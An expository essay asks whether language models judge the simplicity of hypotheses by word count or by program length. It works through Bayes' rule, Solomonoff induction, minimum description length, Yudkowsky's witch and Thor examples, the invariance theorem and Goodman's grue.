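# Do language models judge simplicity by words or by programs?

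## What makes one hypothesis simpler than another?

Occam's razor is the principle that, when several hypotheses (possible explanations) account for the same facts, the simpler ones should be preferred. It is named after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea through many medieval thinkers back to Aristotle. People agree much less about what "simpler" means. One hypothesis may take fewer words to state while its rival takes a shorter computer program to carry out, so two people who both accept the razor may prefer different hypotheses. This difference matters in practice for language models, the AI systems that learn to continue a text from huge amounts of human writing. People now ask these models to weigh explanations, and the models have learned most of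 what they know from words.

### Many hypotheses fit the same facts

Observations alone can't establish which hypothesis is true, because any finite set of them fits many hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. The watch may be right, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward three hours. All three hypotheses explain the reading perfectly. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the data, but someone who believed all of these hypotheses equally could not use the watch to tell the time.

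Simplicity is the obvious tie-breaker, but there is more than one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* article distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing the theory says exist. The two often conflict. For example, astronomers posited Neptune before anyone had seen it, accepting an extra planet to keep the laws of celestial mechanics simple. Description length descends from elegance, because it measures how much one has to write down rather than how many things exist.

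The razor can also be advice about which theory to work with, or a claim about which theory is more likely to be true. Only the second involves probability, and there the tool is Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the data. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the probability of the hypothesis after considering the data. Since P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, we can compare two hypotheses by multiplying the ratio of their priors by the ratio of their likelihoods. In the watch example, the likelihoods are all close to 1, so nearly all of our confidence that it is one o'clock comes from the prior.

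Simplicity can enter through either the prior or the likelihood. Suppose a hidden number lies between 1 and 10 under one hypothesis and between 1 and 100 under another, and it turns out to be 7. If all numbers in each range are equally likely, that outcome had a probability of 1/10 under the first hypothesis and 1/100 under the second, so it favours the narrower hypothesis by a factor of ten, even if both had the same prior. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets and so has less left for the one that occurred.

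The other route is to favour simple hypotheses in the prior, as the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed for equations in 1921. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. If curves include straight lines as the case with zero bend, the hypothesis that a relationship is a line cannot be more probable than the hypothesis that it is a curve. The objection weakens when the hypotheses exclude each other, so that a line competes only with curves that bend, but it still shows that a preference for simplicity in the prior needs an argument.

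### Why long lists force a razor, and why that is not enough

Part of the argument follows from there being infinitely many hypotheses. If the priors of infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to 1, they cannot all be equal, since equal positive numbers would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to zero. At most nine hypotheses can have a prior above 1/10, and at most 999 can have one above 1/1000. For any threshold above zero, all but finitely many hypotheses have a prior below it.

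How fast the priors shrink remains a free choice. *Typicality Defended* (2007) mentions two possible priors for the Ith simplest theory, 2^(−I) and (6/π²)/I². The tenth theory gets 1/1024 under the first and about 1/164 under the second. *Is this point novel?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to description length. If there are only finitely many hypotheses of each length, the total probability of all hypotheses longer than n must approach zero as n grows.

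This is a weak proof of Occam's razor. A commenter on *Against Occam's Razor*, another LessWrong post, notes that "complexity" can mean anything in the argument. Whether we rank hypotheses by their length in English, in Finnish or in some programming language, the far end of the list must have little probability, so the argument doesn't settle which language to use. A prior can also give the millionth hypothesis more probability than the first, as long as all the probabilities add up to one. A reply in the same discussion adds that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and over a finite set a prior can favour complicated hypotheses as much as one likes.

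### Length as a program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed measuring it in computer programs. Their starting point was the universal machine, a machine that can run any program once it has a suitable description of that program. Fix one such machine, U. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written as a string of symbols, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

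K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the first, but a program that prints the second has to contain essentially the whole number.

No general method can compute K. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is at most that program's length, but in general nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. The value also depends on the choice of U, within a limit whose importance is disputed.

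Program lengths turn into probabilities quite naturally. Suppose that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the machine always knows where a program ends, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as its input. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). These chances add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality, so they can serve as a prior. This is the Solomonoff prior, and under it each additional bit halves a program's weight. To predict a sequence, one lets every program q that assigns probabilities to sequences vote with its weight:

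S(x) = Σ 2^(−L(q)) × q(x)

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that −log₂ S(x) is therefore at most −log₂ q(x) + L(q) for every q in the sum. If a predictor with a 100-bit program does well, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits higher than that predictor's, however long the sequence is.

It is less clear whether this vindicates Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the method is reliable because its mixture is broad, giving some weight to every computable way of producing the data. It is not obvious what the preference for short programs adds. He also notes that every probability distribution corresponds to some measure of description length, so a hypothesis is only ever simple relative to a measure. This is a serious objection to treating program length as the only true measure of simplicity, but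 program length is still usable if the report states that it is the measure being used.

### The coin example

Bayes' rule has an equivalent form in which lengths replace probabilities. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides, drop the term for P(D), which is the same for all hypotheses, and the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimises

−log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the data with its help. A message built this way is called a two-part code, and the principle of minimum description length is to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) describes an ideal version in which both parts are as short as any program can make them, so the sum to minimise is K(H)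 + K(D | H). Vitányi and Li show that this picks much the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule with a universal prior, provided that the data look like a typical outcome of the hypothesis, with no further pattern left in them.

In his essay *Occam's Razor*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, considers a coin that is tossed six times and lands HTTHHT. This sequence has a probability of 1/64 under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and a probability of 1 under the hypothesis that it was fixed to land HTTHHT. The second hypothesis therefore fits the result 64 times better. Anyone who judged hypotheses only by fit would conclude after every series of tosses that the coin was fixed to land as it did.

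Counting the information that the "fixed" hypothesis has to store solves this problem. Six tosses have 64 possible sequences, so specifying which one the coin will produce takes six bits. If the two programs are otherwise equally long, at c bits, the message lengths compare as follows.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | c | 6 | c + 6 |
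| The coin is fixed to show HTTHHT | c + 6 | 0 | c + 6 |

Six extra bits divide the prior by 64, which exactly cancels the gain in likelihood. The "fixed" hypothesis has moved the data from the second part of the message to the first and saved nothing. (A hypothesis that merely permits the outcome, like "a witch did it", does not even empty the second part.)

Yudkowsky's other sequence, HTHHTHHHTHHHHTHHHHHT, fits a rule in which each run of heads is one longer than the last and is followed by a single tail. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, encoding these 20 tosses takes 20 bits. If the program for the rule is less than 20 bits longer than the fair-coin program, the rule already gives the shorter total description. Otherwise, more tosses will decide between them, because each toss that fits the pattern adds one bit to the fair coin's total and none to the rule's.

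### From a language model's probabilities to bits

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the text's surprisal, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that product. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/4 and the next a probability of 1/8, the pair has a probability of 1/32 and a surprisal of 5 bits.

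Surprisal is a real code length, because arithmetic coding can use the probabilities to turn a text into a message of about that length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, gives each possible next symbol a slice as wide as its probability, keeps the slice of the symbol that comes next, and repeats. Delétang and colleagues give the example of encoding the text AIXI. The A has a probability of 0.45 and narrows the interval to 0–0.45, the first I narrows it to 0.09–0.36, and after all four letters seven binary digits are enough to identify the remaining slice. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at 2 bits. Language models are usually trained to give high probability to the token that actually follows, so they are also being trained to make human text short in this code.

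The code is short only for someone who already has the model. Using Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its size, against 32.3 percent for the compression program gzip. When they counted the model's parameters as part of the message, as a two-part code requires, the total came to about fourteen times the size of the original. One reason surprisal differs from program length is that it leaves out whatever the model has already stored. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) give another in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Surprisal measures information relative to a chosen source of text, while Kolmogorov complexity is defined for the string itself. They call the two theories related but not interchangeable, because a string with a short program may still compress badly under a particular model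 of the source.

### Three lengths for one hypothesis

We now have three ways to measure the length of a hypothesis: verbal length, the number of words or tokens needed to state it in ordinary language; surprisal; and program length, the number of bits in a program that carries it out on a stated machine. The example below uses three guesses about what an unopened computer file contains, with invented surprisals and rough program lengths.

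| Guess | Verbal length | Surprisal | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It holds one thousand 9s in a row" | 8 words | 45 bits | at most about 250 bits |
| "Row a in 9s thousand one holds it" | 8 words | 95 bits | the same |
| "It holds the text of Hamlet" | 6 words | 25 bits | probably over 100,000 bits |

The first figure for program length comes from a loop that Rathmanner and Hutter give, `for(i=0;i<1000;i++) printf("9");`, which has 32 characters of 8 bits each and would run on a machine that reads C directly. Scrambling the words doesn't change the word count or the program, but it makes the sentence much less expected. Of the three hypotheses, the guess about Hamlet has the fewest words and the lowest surprisal, but it needs by far the longest program, because a program that prints the play must contain it in some form.

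Another limitation of surprisal is that it measures how expected a wording is rather than how probable the model would judge the claim to be if asked. A familiar falsehood can have very low surprisal. To learn which hypotheses a model favours, we have to look at how it chooses between them or what it predicts from them.

Because language models learn from human text, they may favour hypotheses that are short or familiar in words over hypotheses that are short as programs. Testing this requires cases where the hypothesis that is shorter in words is longer as a program.

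## Why can a short sentence hide a complicated hypothesis?

People often state Occam's razor as advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein jokingly suggested one: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." This eleven-word explanation fits any facts, and it is the best-known hypothesis that is short in words but long as a program. In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky uses it to argue that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity.

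### Words are labels

He argues that speakers use words as labels for concepts their listeners already have. Someone who hears "witch" fills in, from memory, a human being with wishes and grudges and a magical power to act on them, without the sentence getting any longer. The length of a sentence therefore reflects how much the speaker had to add to what the listener knew, which may be a small part of the whole hypothesis.

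Yudkowsky then shortens the sentence to its initials, "Tldtsiawsdi!", and notes that speaker and listener could agree to say "Fnord!" instead. The hypothesis is now one word long but no simpler, because the speaker first had to explain what "Fnord!" means. Anyone can define a word for a favourite hypothesis, so a measure of simplicity that ignores the length of definitions can rank any hypothesis as the simplest.

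One remedy is to treat a defined term as exactly as complex as its definition, as Kornai (2021) proposes in *Vocabulary*, a paper on which words form the core of a language. "Fnord" would then be as complex as the eleven words it replaces. But some words have to be left undefined, and Kornai counts each of these primitives as one unit. If "witch" were a primitive, the count would again leave out its complexity.

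Yudkowsky's main example is lightning. Norse people see a bolt and suppose that a powerful agent, Thor, was angry and threw it. The rival hypothesis is Maxwell's equations, which describe how electric and magnetic fields behave. Thor is much quicker to explain to a person, because everyone knows what anger is, while an explanation of Maxwell's equations has to begin with calculus. But a computer starts with no knowledge of anger or physics. A fairly short program can simulate Maxwell's equations, while a program for Thor has to be longer because it must produce a mind that gets angry. Anger seems simple to us only because we don't see the neural circuitry behind it. Yudkowsky compares explaining anger from scratch to explaining why the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* is funny to aliens who have no sense of humour.

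A commenter on the essay points out that the example depends on Thor being emotional. If intelligence in general had a short mathematical description, a program for some intelligent god might be short too, perhaps shorter than the known laws of physics with all their particles. Others replied that to explain lightning, the program has to specify a mind that wants electricity to behave as Maxwell's equations describe, and such a program is probably much longer than the equations alone.

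The last premise is that when sentence length and program length disagree, program length should set the prior. The essay supports this mostly with the intuition that Maxwell's equations ought to be, in some sense, simpler than a human brain. Program length makes that intuition precise, but someone who doesn't share the intuition could accept everything Yudkowsky says about labels and still reject his conclusion.

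### Two complaints about the witch

Yudkowsky objects to the witch hypothesis on two separate grounds. "Witch" is a complicated concept, which lowers the prior, P(H), and "she did it" predicts nothing in particular, which keeps the likelihood, P(D | H), low. A witch could have made a series of coin flips land in any order, so blaming her doesn't make the observed order any more probable. Yudkowsky says the trick is in the word "it", because the speaker still has to say what the witch did.

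The length of a hypothesis's program doesn't determine how well it predicts. The fair-coin hypothesis has a short program but predicts no particular sequence of tosses. A detailed simulation of one particular witch, who always makes coins alternate between heads and tails, would need an enormous program but predict the tosses perfectly.

### The witch in bits

A two-part code shows how much each fault costs. Suppose someone observes 1,000 digits that alternate, 0101010101 and so on, and wants to send them to a friend in the shortest message. The costs below rest on four assumptions:

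- The friend has a machine that runs a simple programming language, in which each character takes 8 bits.
- Digits that follow no stated rule take 1 bit each.
- A program that simulates a witch takes 1,000,000 bits. This is about 125 kilobytes and probably far too little for a human mind.
- Marking where one part of the message ends and the next begins is free.

To list the digits, the message needs the command `print` and a space, which take 48 bits, followed by 1,000 bits of digits. In *Seeing and Speaking*, a study of how people describe complex images, Sun and Firestone (2021) write the program for twelve alternating digits as `print [0,1]*6`. Changing the 6 to 500 gives a program for the repeat rule that is 15 characters, or 120 bits, and the message needs nothing else.

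| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the digits | Total | Total if the witch is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digits are random, so list them | 48 | 1,000 | 1,048 | 1,048 |
| "01" repeats 500 times | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| A witch did it, so list what she did | 1,000,048 | 1,000 | 1,001,048 | 1,048 |
| A witch did it by repeating "01" 500 times | 1,000,120 | 0 | 1,000,120 | 120 |

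The repeat rule takes 928 fewer bits than listing the digits, which makes it more probable by a factor of 2^928, a number with 280 digits. The witch hypothesis saves no bits, because even if the friend already has the whole concept of a witch and the accusation takes no bits, the digits still have to be listed in full. In the fourth column, the million bits encode the concept of a witch, and the 1,000 bits list the digits, which the hypothesis fails to predict.

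Yudkowsky's sequence has only ten digits, which is too short for the rule to save bits in this language. Listing the digits takes 58 bits, while `print [0,1]*5` takes 104. The rule gives a shorter message only for sequences of 66 digits or more, and that threshold would be different in another programming language.

A commenter called Steven objected that witches are not so unpredictable. He thought a witch would be more likely to produce 01010101 than 00011011, so naming her should shorten the rest of the message. If she were equally likely to pick any of about a million neat patterns, for example, specifying her choice would take 20 bits instead of 1,000. Yudkowsky replied that the message now contains an accusation of witchcraft, then a program, then the coded data, and that one could send the program and the data without the accusation. The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case,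 where the witch follows the rule exactly, so the rule alone specifies the data.

Steven agreed that a patterned sequence may favour witchcraft over pure chance, but never over the simpler hypothesis that something odd other than witchcraft is going on. With the bit counts above, the hypothesis that a witch is producing alternating digits would become more probable than chance after slightly more than a million digits, but the repeat rule alone would still be favoured over the witch by a million bits.

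This reply works because the witch explains only one thing. If a simulation of her also predicted her quarrels, her letters and the weather over her house, the message would have to include the simulation only once. Including it would be worthwhile if it saved more than a million bits in total.

Another objection in the discussion relies on the same kind of saving. The Norse already knew about human beings, so any model of their world had to include angry agents. Adding Thor then requires describing only what distinguishes him from a person, mainly his power over lightning. Similarly, if a household has a cat and a bowl of milk is empty in the morning, the complexity of the cat's brain doesn't count against the hypothesis that the cat drank it, because we already know the cat is there. I think this objection largely succeeds against the claim that Thor is too complicated because he has a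 mind, but it doesn't help with prediction. Even if Thor added nothing to the description, we would still have to describe every detail of the lightning, as with the witch in the last column.

In practice, nobody has a program for a witch whose length they could measure. One commenter instead estimated the prior from how surprising the witch hypothesis was, and put the odds at about 2^100 to 1 in favour of chance. The hypothesis conflicted with much of what the commenter had learned about the world, and it arbitrarily picked out one person in the neighbourhood and one of that person's actions. The commenter reckoned that 0101 already suggests how the sequence will continue, so the six remaining digits give the witch hypothesis six bits of support, leaving it 94 bits short. These numbers measure conflict with experience, though they look like description lengths, and a hypothesis can be surprising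 without needing a long program.

### Where words and programs disagree

We can compare length in words with length as a program by checking whether the two measures rank several hypotheses in the same order. It makes little sense to ask whether a single hypothesis is longer in words than as a program, because a word is not a fixed number of bits.

Anger and the repeat rule provide two of the three cases in the comparison below. The third is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both it and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. That takes 36 words, even without the starting row. This Python program includes the starting row and prints each new row as a binary number:

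```
x=1
while 1:print(bin(x));x^=2*x|4*x
```

It has 36 characters, counting the line break, or 288 bits.

| Hypothesis | Verbal length | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| "The thunder god is angry" | 5 words | over 1,000,000 bits, if a mind costs what the witch did |
| "Zeros and ones alternate for a thousand digits" | 8 words | 120 bits |
| Rule 30 | 36 words | 288 bits |

The alternating digits are simpler than Rule 30 by both measures. The angry god is the shortest in words but the longest as a program. Similarly, "They laughed because it was funny" has six words, but a program that could tell what people find funny would need a good part of a human mind. Rule 30 takes many words to describe because English has no everyday label for what it does, and the same is true of Maxwell's equations.

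Verbal length and program length tend to rise together for things that people build from visible parts. Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, asked 465 people to write instructions for drawing or building objects from a set of 2,000, including vehicles, furniture and castles. A known graphics program had generated each object from lines and circles or from blocks. People used more words for objects with longer programs, though the strength of this relationship varied a lot between kinds of object. Explaining these objects didn't require invoking a mind, so the experiment leaves out the cases where Yudkowsky expects verbal length to mislead.

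A short description can also correspond to a long program when no minds or magic are involved. Sun and Firestone collected more than 10,000 spoken descriptions of shapes, grids of coloured dots and the paths of moving dots. The descriptions were longest for images of medium complexity and shorter for the most complex ones. In the grid experiment, each image had 36 dots in six shades of blue, arranged anywhere from perfectly orderly to thoroughly shuffled. An exact program for a shuffled grid has to list the dots, but people gave the shuffled grids short descriptions.

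Sun and Firestone suggest that the mind compresses such images by discarding detail, much as someone might call a string of digits "random" without repeating it. Such a description is short because it states a hypothesis about how the image arose and omits the data needed to reproduce it. "She did it" is brief for the same reason. People had been asked only to describe the grids. In the shape experiment, where the instructions suggested saying enough for someone else to draw the shape, description lengths levelled off before they dipped.

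### Short names for common things

*Occam's Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts*, a post on LessWrong, argues that verbal length is still a sensible everyday heuristic because common things get short names. If a ship sinks, "a storm destroyed it" is a simple explanation and "a green scaly sea-dragon with three horns destroyed it" is a complicated one. We have a word for storms because we often meet them. If we often met the dragons instead, we might call them "blicks", and a storm would need a long description, with rain, gusts of wind and electrical discharges. So when we prefer short explanations, we are partly favouring the kinds of thing that have happened before.

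Linguists have good evidence that frequent words are shorter, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation in a Logographic Script* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in almost all of a sample of 986 languages. In *The optimality of word lengths*, Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) measured how closely languages follow it. On their scale, a language scores 0 percent if its word lengths are assigned to its words at random, and 100 percent if the most frequent word has the shortest length, the next most frequent has the next shortest, and so on. Languages averaged 62 or 67 percent for written words, depending on the texts. It is also plausible that frequent use causes words to become shorter, since people who often mention a refrigerator start to say "fridge".

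In an ideal code, something with probability p gets a label of −log₂ p bits. If storms caused half of all shipwrecks and dragons caused one in a million, their labels would be 1 bit and about 20 bits long, so choosing the shorter label would mean choosing the more probable cause. Real words differ because their length depends on how often people talk about a thing, not how often it happens. People talk about witches, ghosts and gods a great deal, so these have short names regardless of how likely they are to cause a shipwreck.

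Word length also tracks how complicated a meaning seems to people. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *The length of words reflects their conceptual complexity*, had 246 people rate the meanings of 499 English words from simple to complex. The ratings correlated at 0.67 with the number of speech sounds in the word. When they translated the words into 79 other languages, length correlated positively with rated complexity in every one, at an average of 0.34, or 0.22 after they allowed for word frequency. This gives some support to using verbal length as a guide to complexity, but the raters judged how hard a meaning was to understand and how many parts it had. Yudkowsky's point about anger is that a meaning can feel easy and still require a complicated mechanism.

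The main objection to the LessWrong post came from a commenter, Manfred. He wrote that in ordinary language hardly anything is simpler than "god did it", and that it explains the fossil record, rainbows and the way light and heavy objects fall together in a vacuum equally well. A measure that counted the size of the concepts would favour evolution, diffraction and gravity instead, because god is a complicated concept with a short name. Someone replied that the word that adds the most complexity is really "it". Manfred's point matches Yudkowsky's complaint about the witch's prior, and the reply matches his complaint about the lack of prediction.

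Manfred also explained why natural language works as well as it does. Each small hypothesis belongs to a larger one about what the universe is like, and the larger one stays simpler if it keeps reusing the same parts. Words mostly name parts that we have seen before. Wong and colleagues put this trade-off into numbers. They wrote the programs for their objects in four versions, each with a larger library of ready-made parts. A larger library makes each program shorter, since it can call for a "wheel" instead of drawing the lines, but the library itself has to be stored. They added the two costs:

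total cost = size of the library + average length of the programs

The total was lowest for medium-sized libraries, which contained parts such as windows and wheels. For most kinds of object, these libraries also best predicted which words people used. Ordinary vocabulary seems to balance short descriptions against the need to store more concepts, at least for drawings and block towers. Counting only the words in a sentence leaves out the size of the library.

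The post's author pointed to the linguist Morris Swadesh's list of basic vocabulary as a possible core of concepts that are easy to describe in any culture, but the list doesn't suit that purpose well. Swadesh wanted words that are easy to identify in every language, so that linguists could trace how languages are related, and Kornai finds the list entirely inadequate for defining other words. A dictionary definition of "random" uses "plan", "aim" and "pattern", none of which is on the list. Some words on the list, such as "good" and "because", are short and familiar but would be extremely hard to program. Words that children learn early are not reliably simple either. Infants learn "mama" before "light", although a mother is far more complicated than light.

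The author later said the post was meant to explore how people judge complexity, not to argue for or against natural language as a measure of it. The author worried that an AI choosing its models by Kolmogorov complexity would understand the world so differently from us that we could hardly talk to it. Language models raise nearly the opposite worry, because they learn our labels from our own text and may also learn to treat anger, gods and witches as simple. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether programs measure simplicity better than English does. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called English a perfectly good choice of reference language.

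## Is program length any less arbitrary than sentence length?

Anyone can shorten a long hypothesis in English by naming it "Fnord". The designer of a programming language can do the same by giving a long program a one-letter name. Defenders of program length cite a theorem that limits how much this trick can shorten a program, but that limit can be far larger than the differences in length between the hypotheses people want to compare.

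### The invariance theorem

The theorem rests on the idea of an interpreter, a program that makes one machine behave like another. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives Solomonoff's definition: a machine U is universal if, for every machine V, there is a string v such that

U(vx) = V(x)

for every input x. The string v is the interpreter. Now suppose that p is the shortest program that makes V print some object s. If we put v in front of p, the combined program makes U print s too. U may have an even shorter program for s, but its shortest program can't be longer than this one:

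K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + length(v)

If V is also universal, the same argument works with the machines swapped. The longer of the two interpreters sets the translation constant, c, and the complexity of any object differs between the two machines by at most c bits. This result is called the invariance theorem. Yudkowsky relies on it in *Occam's Razor* when he tells readers who dislike Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that they can use another language for a constant penalty. A difference of up to c bits in length changes a probability by a factor of up to 2^c.

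### How large is a constant?

The constant doesn't depend on the object, but it can be large. Suppose c is 5,000 bits, or 625 characters of code, which is short for an interpreter. On the machine used earlier, the rule that "01" repeats 500 times took 120 bits and Rule 30 took 288, so the repeat rule was more probable by a factor of 2^168. On a second machine, the theorem allows the repeat rule to take as many as 5,120 bits and Rule 30 to take only a few. When both programs are shorter than the constant, the theorem doesn't settle which hypothesis is simpler.

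More data can make up for a bad choice of machine. Suppose the second machine needs the full 5,000 extra bits for the repeat rule but can list digits in as few bits as the first. The table compares the two hypotheses on longer and longer runs of alternating digits.

| Digits observed | List the digits, either machine | Repeat rule, first machine | Repeat rule, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 148 bits | 112 bits | 5,112 bits |
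| 1,000 | 1,048 bits | 120 bits | 5,120 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,048 bits | 128 bits | 5,128 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,048 bits | 144 bits | 5,144 bits |

At 1,000 digits, which hypothesis is better depends on the machine. After slightly more than 5,000 digits, the same hypothesis is better whichever machine is used, and from then on the difference between the machines matters less and less.

The same holds for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when the Solomonoff prior is used to predict a program's output of 0s and 1s, the Kolmogorov complexity of that output limits the number of wrong predictions. A worse machine can therefore raise that limit only by a constant. Five thousand extra mistakes hardly matter over a billion predictions, but a constant that large can matter when someone wants to explain a single event, such as why a ship sank.

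It also matters whether we choose the machines before or after we see the data. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the complexities per digit that they assign to it converge. In the example above, the largest possible difference is 5 bits per digit after 1,000 digits and 0.005 after a million. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be "literally anything".

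The arbitrariness matters more for a system that has to act on its predictions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose its actions. They show that an unlucky or hostile choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically. No invariance theorem is known for AIXI. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer after each mistake, an agent can make mistakes that keep it from the evidence that would correct it.

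### Can we rule out the unnatural machines?

Defenders of program length can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, for example, states that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. This is plausible for the programming languages people use, but it leaves "reasonable" undefined.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how easy it is to construct an unreasonable machine. If a string s records a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine will almost certainly need about a million bits to print it. A second machine could print s when its input is the single digit 0. When the input starts with 1, it would ignore the 1 and run the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is universal, and nearly every other program is just one bit longer on it. But it gives s a probability of at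 least 1/2 instead of about 2^(−1,000,000).

The odd machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole of s to imitate the odd one. Müller hoped to use this difference to give natural machines more weight. He imagined feeding random bits to a machine until it began to imitate another, then feeding random bits to that one, and so on. If this random walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's weight.

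The walk from machine to machine doesn't settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines along which the chance of moving to the next machine keeps rising, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28 percent chance of never coming back. He found smaller collections of machines for which the method works, but someone still has to choose the collection.

Müller also gives a more general reason to expect such attempts to fail. To measure the complexity of a box of gas, for instance, we have to write its state as a string, and we could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Different ways of writing the states make different states simple, and the mathematics of programs gives no reason to prefer one way over another. He concludes that no method can completely remove the dependence on the machine.

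Picking the machine with the shortest description doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because measuring that description takes a machine, and someone can design one that gives itself the shortest code. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection to requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine, since this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Green and grue

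The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for ordinary words in 1955, before anyone had defined complexity by programs. He invented the word "grue". In one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the data equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first observed in 2030.

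"Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But people could grow up with the word "grue", and with "bleen" for things that are blue if first observed before 2030 and green otherwise. They would have to mention the date to define "green".

| Hypothesis | In English | In the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds stay green | "All emeralds are green" (4 words) | "All emeralds are grue if observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise" (11 words) |
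| New emeralds are blue from 2030 | "All emeralds are green if observed before 2030 and blue otherwise" (11 words) | "All emeralds are grue" (4 words) |

Program length has the same symmetry as sentence length. If a machine's shortest instruction prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, a program that prints only 0s has to be longer, because it must cancel the switch to 1s.

Grue also shows when data can't make up for a bad choice of machine. Until 2030 the two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so a million more green emeralds wouldn't change the ratio between them set by the prior. The first emerald found after that date would show which hypothesis was right, but a speaker of the other language could then propose a version of "grue" that switches in 2031. The limit on wrong predictions eventually stops this. If "always green" takes 100 bits on a machine, a Solomonoff predictor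 using that machine can't be wrong about the colour more than about 100 times, though it could still be wrong about the next emerald.

### A human brain as the universal machine

If no machine is privileged, we could choose one that understands English. Someone on LessWrong suggested simulating a person in an empty room with an endless notebook and unlimited time. The program is a set of instructions in English, and the output is whatever the person writes down, such as a coded record of what somebody saw and heard. Since the instructions may include a computer program to carry out by hand, this is a universal machine in the formal sense, provided the person never dies, tires or makes mistakes.

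On this machine, Heinlein's witch becomes one of the simplest hypotheses, because his sentence takes 384 bits (48 characters at 8 bits each) and the simulated person already knows what a witch is.

The first reply is that, as before, anyone who blames the witch still has to say what she did. For the 1,000 alternating digits, the accusation takes 384 bits and the digits take another 1,000, for a total of 1,384. Using a program instead takes 328 bits, with 208 for the instruction "Run the following program:" and 120 for the repeat rule.

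The person who made the suggestion answered that daily experience is more like a video than a string of digits, and that a brain's knowledge of the world should help compress it. This is probably true, but it doesn't favor the witch explanation over others, because knowing what streets and faces look like shortens the description of a street whether or not a witch lives there.

The second reply is that a brain is a strange choice of prior, because it contains what its owner has already learned. Suppose a coin was equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then landed heads ten times. The tosses make the two-headed coin 1,024 times as probable as the fair one. Someone who saw them might store this lesson in their brain as a code for "two-headed" that is ten bits shorter than the code for "fair". If we use those code lengths as a prior and then count the same tosses as evidence, the odds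 rise to more than a million to one, because we have counted the tosses twice. The brain is a posterior, the result of updating on past data, so it can serve as a prior only for data it hasn't yet used.

Similarly, the probabilities a trained language model assigns before it receives a prompt already reflect its training text, so they are a prior relative to the prompt and a posterior relative to the training text.

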